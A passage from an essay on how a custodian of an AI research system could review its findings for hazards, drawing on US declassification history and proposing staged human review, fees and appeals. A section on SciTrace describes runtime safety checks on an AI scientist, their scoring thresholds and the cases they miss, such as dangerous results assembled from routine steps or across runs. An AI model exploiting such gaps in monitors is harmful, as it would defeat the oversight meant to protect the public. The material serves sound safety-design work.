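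Such a rule is quick and fairly consistent, but it can easily stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. Environmental researchers complained that this one kept them from learning about hazards caused by nuclear work. Between 1992 and 1997, three studies commissioned by the department itself called for abolishing the Formerly Restricted Data category, arguing that other rules could protect the information. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board recommended moving the information into other categories. David reports that the board considered this information often obsolete but extremely hard to declassify. The category is still in the law. Moving a piece of information into or out of it requires the agreement of two departments, and abolishing it requires an act of Congress.

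Broad categories can also lead reviewers to withhold information that is already public. In the 1960s and 1970s, US defense secretaries published the size of the missile force, which was 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titan IIs and 656 missiles on submarines. Burr found that Pentagon reviewers later blacked out these numbers in old documents, under a category covering "military plans, weapons systems, or operations". They also removed them from charts that had appeared in a public report in 1971, though the Pentagon restored those charts after an appeal. In another document, Burr was able to fill in many of the missing numbers from published reports.

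The remedy is to review the rules themselves, which takes far fewer decisions than reviewing everything they cover. In the 1990s, the Energy Department had scientists, historians and officials reconsider, with public comment, what nuclear information should stay secret. The commission considered this a model for other agencies. A custodian could give each rule an expiry date and a named person who must justify renewing it, and could make an exception for anything already public.

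Rules that release findings would save more work than rules that withhold them, because nearly all findings are harmless. If 300 of the week's 1,000 findings were predicted crystal structures, a rule that cleared all of them except those containing toxic or radioactive elements might remove close to 300 decisions. A rule against one kind of pathogen research might remove two or three. But agencies' reluctance to certify harmless files suggests that few people would sign a rule that releases findings unless the custodian shared the blame for any mistakes. Neither kind of rule helps much with a new type of hazard.

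### Releasing on a fixed date

President Clinton's 1995 order set a 2000 deadline for opening records more than 25 years old. It was meant to make declassification the default, so that an agency could no longer keep its records secret by doing nothing.

According to David, exemptions and extensions weakened the order. Agencies could exempt single records for any of nine reasons, propose further reasons in their guides, or ask the White House to exempt whole series of files. In 1998 the White House approved exemptions for series at ten agencies and offices. At the CIA, these exemptions covered 94.5 million pages, or 60% of the records that the order would otherwise have opened. Most of the exempted series whose details are known were to stay secret for 50 years.

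The government kept postponing the deadline for the remaining records. In 1999 President Clinton moved it to 2001, or to 2003 for records that involved more than one agency. In 2003 President Bush moved it to the end of 2006 and added new grounds for delay, which agencies could combine. For example, a 1962 Army microfilm that also contained State Department information got five extra years for being microfilm and three for involving two agencies, so it would become public at the end of 2014.

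Automatic release didn't save much reading either. Hardly any agency released records in bulk, even old and low-level ones, so in practice the release date became a deadline for finishing the review. Most agencies saved time by reviewing whole documents on a "pass-fail" basis. If one word still needed protection, they withheld the entire document, and anyone who wanted the rest had to file a request.

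The deadline did make agencies work faster. They declassified far more after 1995 than before (see the earlier figures). The deadline also exposed at least one unnecessary exemption. A 1995 agreement had permanently exempted all FBI records on privacy grounds. By November 2006 the FBI had made a preliminary review of its older records, found that it didn't need a blanket exemption, and stopped relying on it.

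President Obama's 2009 order tightened the system by requiring exempted information to become public within 50 years. The exceptions are human intelligence sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction, which can stay secret for another 25 years. A custodian would need a similar exception for hazards that don't diminish with time.

A release date could work well for hazards that fade. A reviewer who withholds a report of a software flaw could set a date six months away, by which time the maintainers should have fixed the flaw. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to justify it in writing for each finding. But the date should apply only to findings that someone has read, or the custodian would also release the hazards in the unread backlog.

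### Producing fewer findings that need review

A custodian can avoid some decisions by keeping the AI away from certain questions. Anthropic did something like this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. A block that broad also stops work on vaccines and antidotes. A narrower limit, such as answering questions about enhancing pathogens only for vetted users, would stop less of that work. Such limits are most useful where findings need the scarcest reviewers. They don't help with hazards that appear in unexpected places, as the HAWK attack did.

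#### Checks during the research

Another approach is to look for hazards while the AI is still working. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds such checks to SafeScientist, an AI research system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. SafeScientist already had safety filters, but each worked separately, so a warning about an idea didn't reach the stage that planned the experiment. SciTrace keeps a record of warnings that every later stage can use.

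SciTrace also checks each use of a tool, such as a database search or a simulation, before the tool runs. It uses a language model to assess whether the overall request is harmful, whether this step would complete a dangerous sequence, and whether the step is unsafe on its own. Each of the first two problems adds 0.4 to a risk score, and the third adds up to 0.2. SciTrace blocks steps that score above 0.5 and proposes a safer alternative for scores from 0.4 to 0.5. A step that completes a dangerous sequence scores only 0.4 if the request and the step itself are judged safe, so SciTrace proposes an alternative instead of blocking it.

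In 80 test tasks, SafeScientist approved every step, but another model, GPT-4o, judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of these tasks (79%). It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. In one case it missed, three routine queries combined an employee's identity, publications and salary band. The extra checks made each run 37% to 44% slower.

These results are useful because hazards that arise from combinations are hard to spot in a finished paper. But all the test tasks were risky, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate for ordinary research. One of the successes suggests that false positives could be a problem. The task was to study antibiotic resistance in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a dangerous bacterium, to design treatments. SciTrace redirected the last step to a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is safer, but researchers trying to treat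 *Klebsiella* infections need information about *Klebsiella* itself.

GPT-4o's judgments are also an imperfect standard. In an informal check on 60 tasks, they correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only 0.62 in materials science and physics. SciTrace also follows the steps within a single run, so it couldn't detect that findings from two different runs were dangerous together.

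Checks like these would reduce the number of hazards more than the number of decisions. Suppose SciTrace stopped 79% of the 52 hazardous findings that the AI would otherwise produce in a year. About 11 would remain, and reviewers wouldn't know which of the roughly 52,000 findings they were. The custodian would save reading time only by trusting the checks enough to leave some findings unread.

#### Matching output to review

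The custodian could also limit how many findings the AI submits. Tomašev and colleagues warn that automated hypothesis generation could move the backlog to the laboratory, and they want AI scientists to weigh the expected value of an idea against the cost of testing it. A custodian could similarly have the AI weigh its findings against the reviewers' time, rank the 1,000 it produces each week, and submit only the best 180. That is slightly fewer than 20 reviewers can read, which leaves some capacity for busy weeks.

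This means giving up 820 findings a week, and a competitor without a limit might publish some of them first. But without a limit, the reviewers would still read only 200, in order of arrival. Choosing the best 180 loses less, especially if many of the others are trivial.

A limit would have side effects that the custodian would have to watch for. The most valuable findings may also be the most dangerous, because a result that gives people new abilities also gives them to attackers. The 180 could therefore include a higher proportion of dangerous findings than the full 1,000. Researchers would also have a reason to bundle several results into one submission, so the custodian would need a fixed definition of a finding.

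### A staged review of 1,000 findings a week

These methods work better in combination, because each suits a different kind of finding. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 weekly findings are in the most dangerous fields, such as pathogens and toxins, and these 50 contain 80% of the hazards. People read all 50. The classifier from the earlier example, which flags 95% of hazardous findings and 3% of harmless ones, screens the other 950. It clears about 921 for release and sends the remaining 29 to a reviewer.

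| Weekly work | Findings | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the most dangerous fields, two readers each | 50 | 100 |
| Other findings that the classifier flags, one reader each | 29 | 29 |
| Random audit of findings that the classifier clears | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals, two new readers each | 12 | 24 |
| Total | | 173 |

The 20 reviewers can do 200 readings a week, so they have about 13% to spare. At least 12 of them would have to be specialists in the dangerous fields, because those fields account for the 100 first readings and, on the error rates assumed below, about 18 of the 24 readings on appeal.

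These estimates assume that each reader misses 10% of hazards and wrongly withholds 10% of harmless findings, and that two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found for language models. Where two people read a finding, either can withhold it. Before any appeals, this system would release about 2.9 hazardous findings a year, compared with about 7.5 if the classifier screened all 1,000 findings and one person read each one it flagged.

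The readers would also withhold about 11 harmless findings and one hazardous finding a week. Many of these findings would have no human author to complain, so the custodian should send all 12 to appeal automatically. If one new reader could release a finding on appeal, that person's mistakes would let out about 4.9 more hazardous findings a year, which is more than the rest of the system lets out. If two new readers had to agree, that number would fall to 1.6 a year, and they would still release about nine of the 11 harmless findings each week.

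That makes about 4.5 hazardous releases a year, of which 2.7 would be in the most dangerous fields. If any one of those could cause a pandemic, that rate is too high. The custodian would then have to restrict such findings to vetted recipients or keep the AI out of those fields, which would also free more than 100 readings a week.

Auditing 20 cleared findings a week is far too little to prove that hazards among them are rare, but it could reveal a serious failure, such as a classifier that clears everything in a new field, particularly if the auditors take extra samples from unfamiliar subjects. At the National Declassification Center, a team of experienced reviewers rechecks samples of reviewed records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does the NDC ensure the quality of declassification reviews?* (2026), a separate team approves the sampling plan. A custodian should separate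 these roles too, because auditors who choose their own samples can avoid difficult cases.

Staging reduces reading by about 83%, but the work still grows with the number of findings. At 10,000 findings a week, the custodian would need at least 173 reviewers, about 118 of them in the most dangerous fields. If it couldn't find them, it would have to limit the AI's output in those fields.

#### Who pays the reviewers?

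Many officials responsible for carrying out the 1995 order told the Moynihan Commission that they were slow to start because their agencies had set aside no new money for it. A custodian's reviewers could have the same problem if they had to compete for money with the people building the AI.

The custodian should pay for the reviews, since it decides how many findings to produce, but it shouldn't employ the reviewers. A company could press its own staff to clear a profitable result. An independent body could instead hire the reviewers and charge the custodian a fee for each finding that doesn't depend on whether they release it.

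The team of 20 reviewers, at $200,000 each, would cost $4 million a year, or about $77 per finding. The body could charge more, about $770 at these rates, for each finding that needs two readers. A fee would also discourage trivial submissions, much as a price for laboratory time would in the economy that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Universities and small laboratories might need public money to cover the fee.

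#### Who may overrule them?

The custodian's managers should not be able to release a finding that the reviewers have withheld. They could still keep a cleared finding private for commercial reasons, but they should have to record this as a business decision, so that nobody later mistakes it for a judgment about danger.

Cases that the two new readers could not settle would go to an appeals panel outside both the company and the reviewing body. The panel could overrule the reviewers in either direction before publication. The commission wanted government appeals to reach further than they did, and recommended that each agency appoint a senior ombudsman to step into disputes before they became lawsuits. The custodian's panel should publish its reasons where it safely can and add its rulings to the rules that reviewers follow, which agencies often failed to do.

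The panel would also need a deadline, say 60 days, and a rule for findings it hasn't decided on by then. Those in the most dangerous fields should stay withheld, and the rest should become public unless the reviewers justify an extension in writing.
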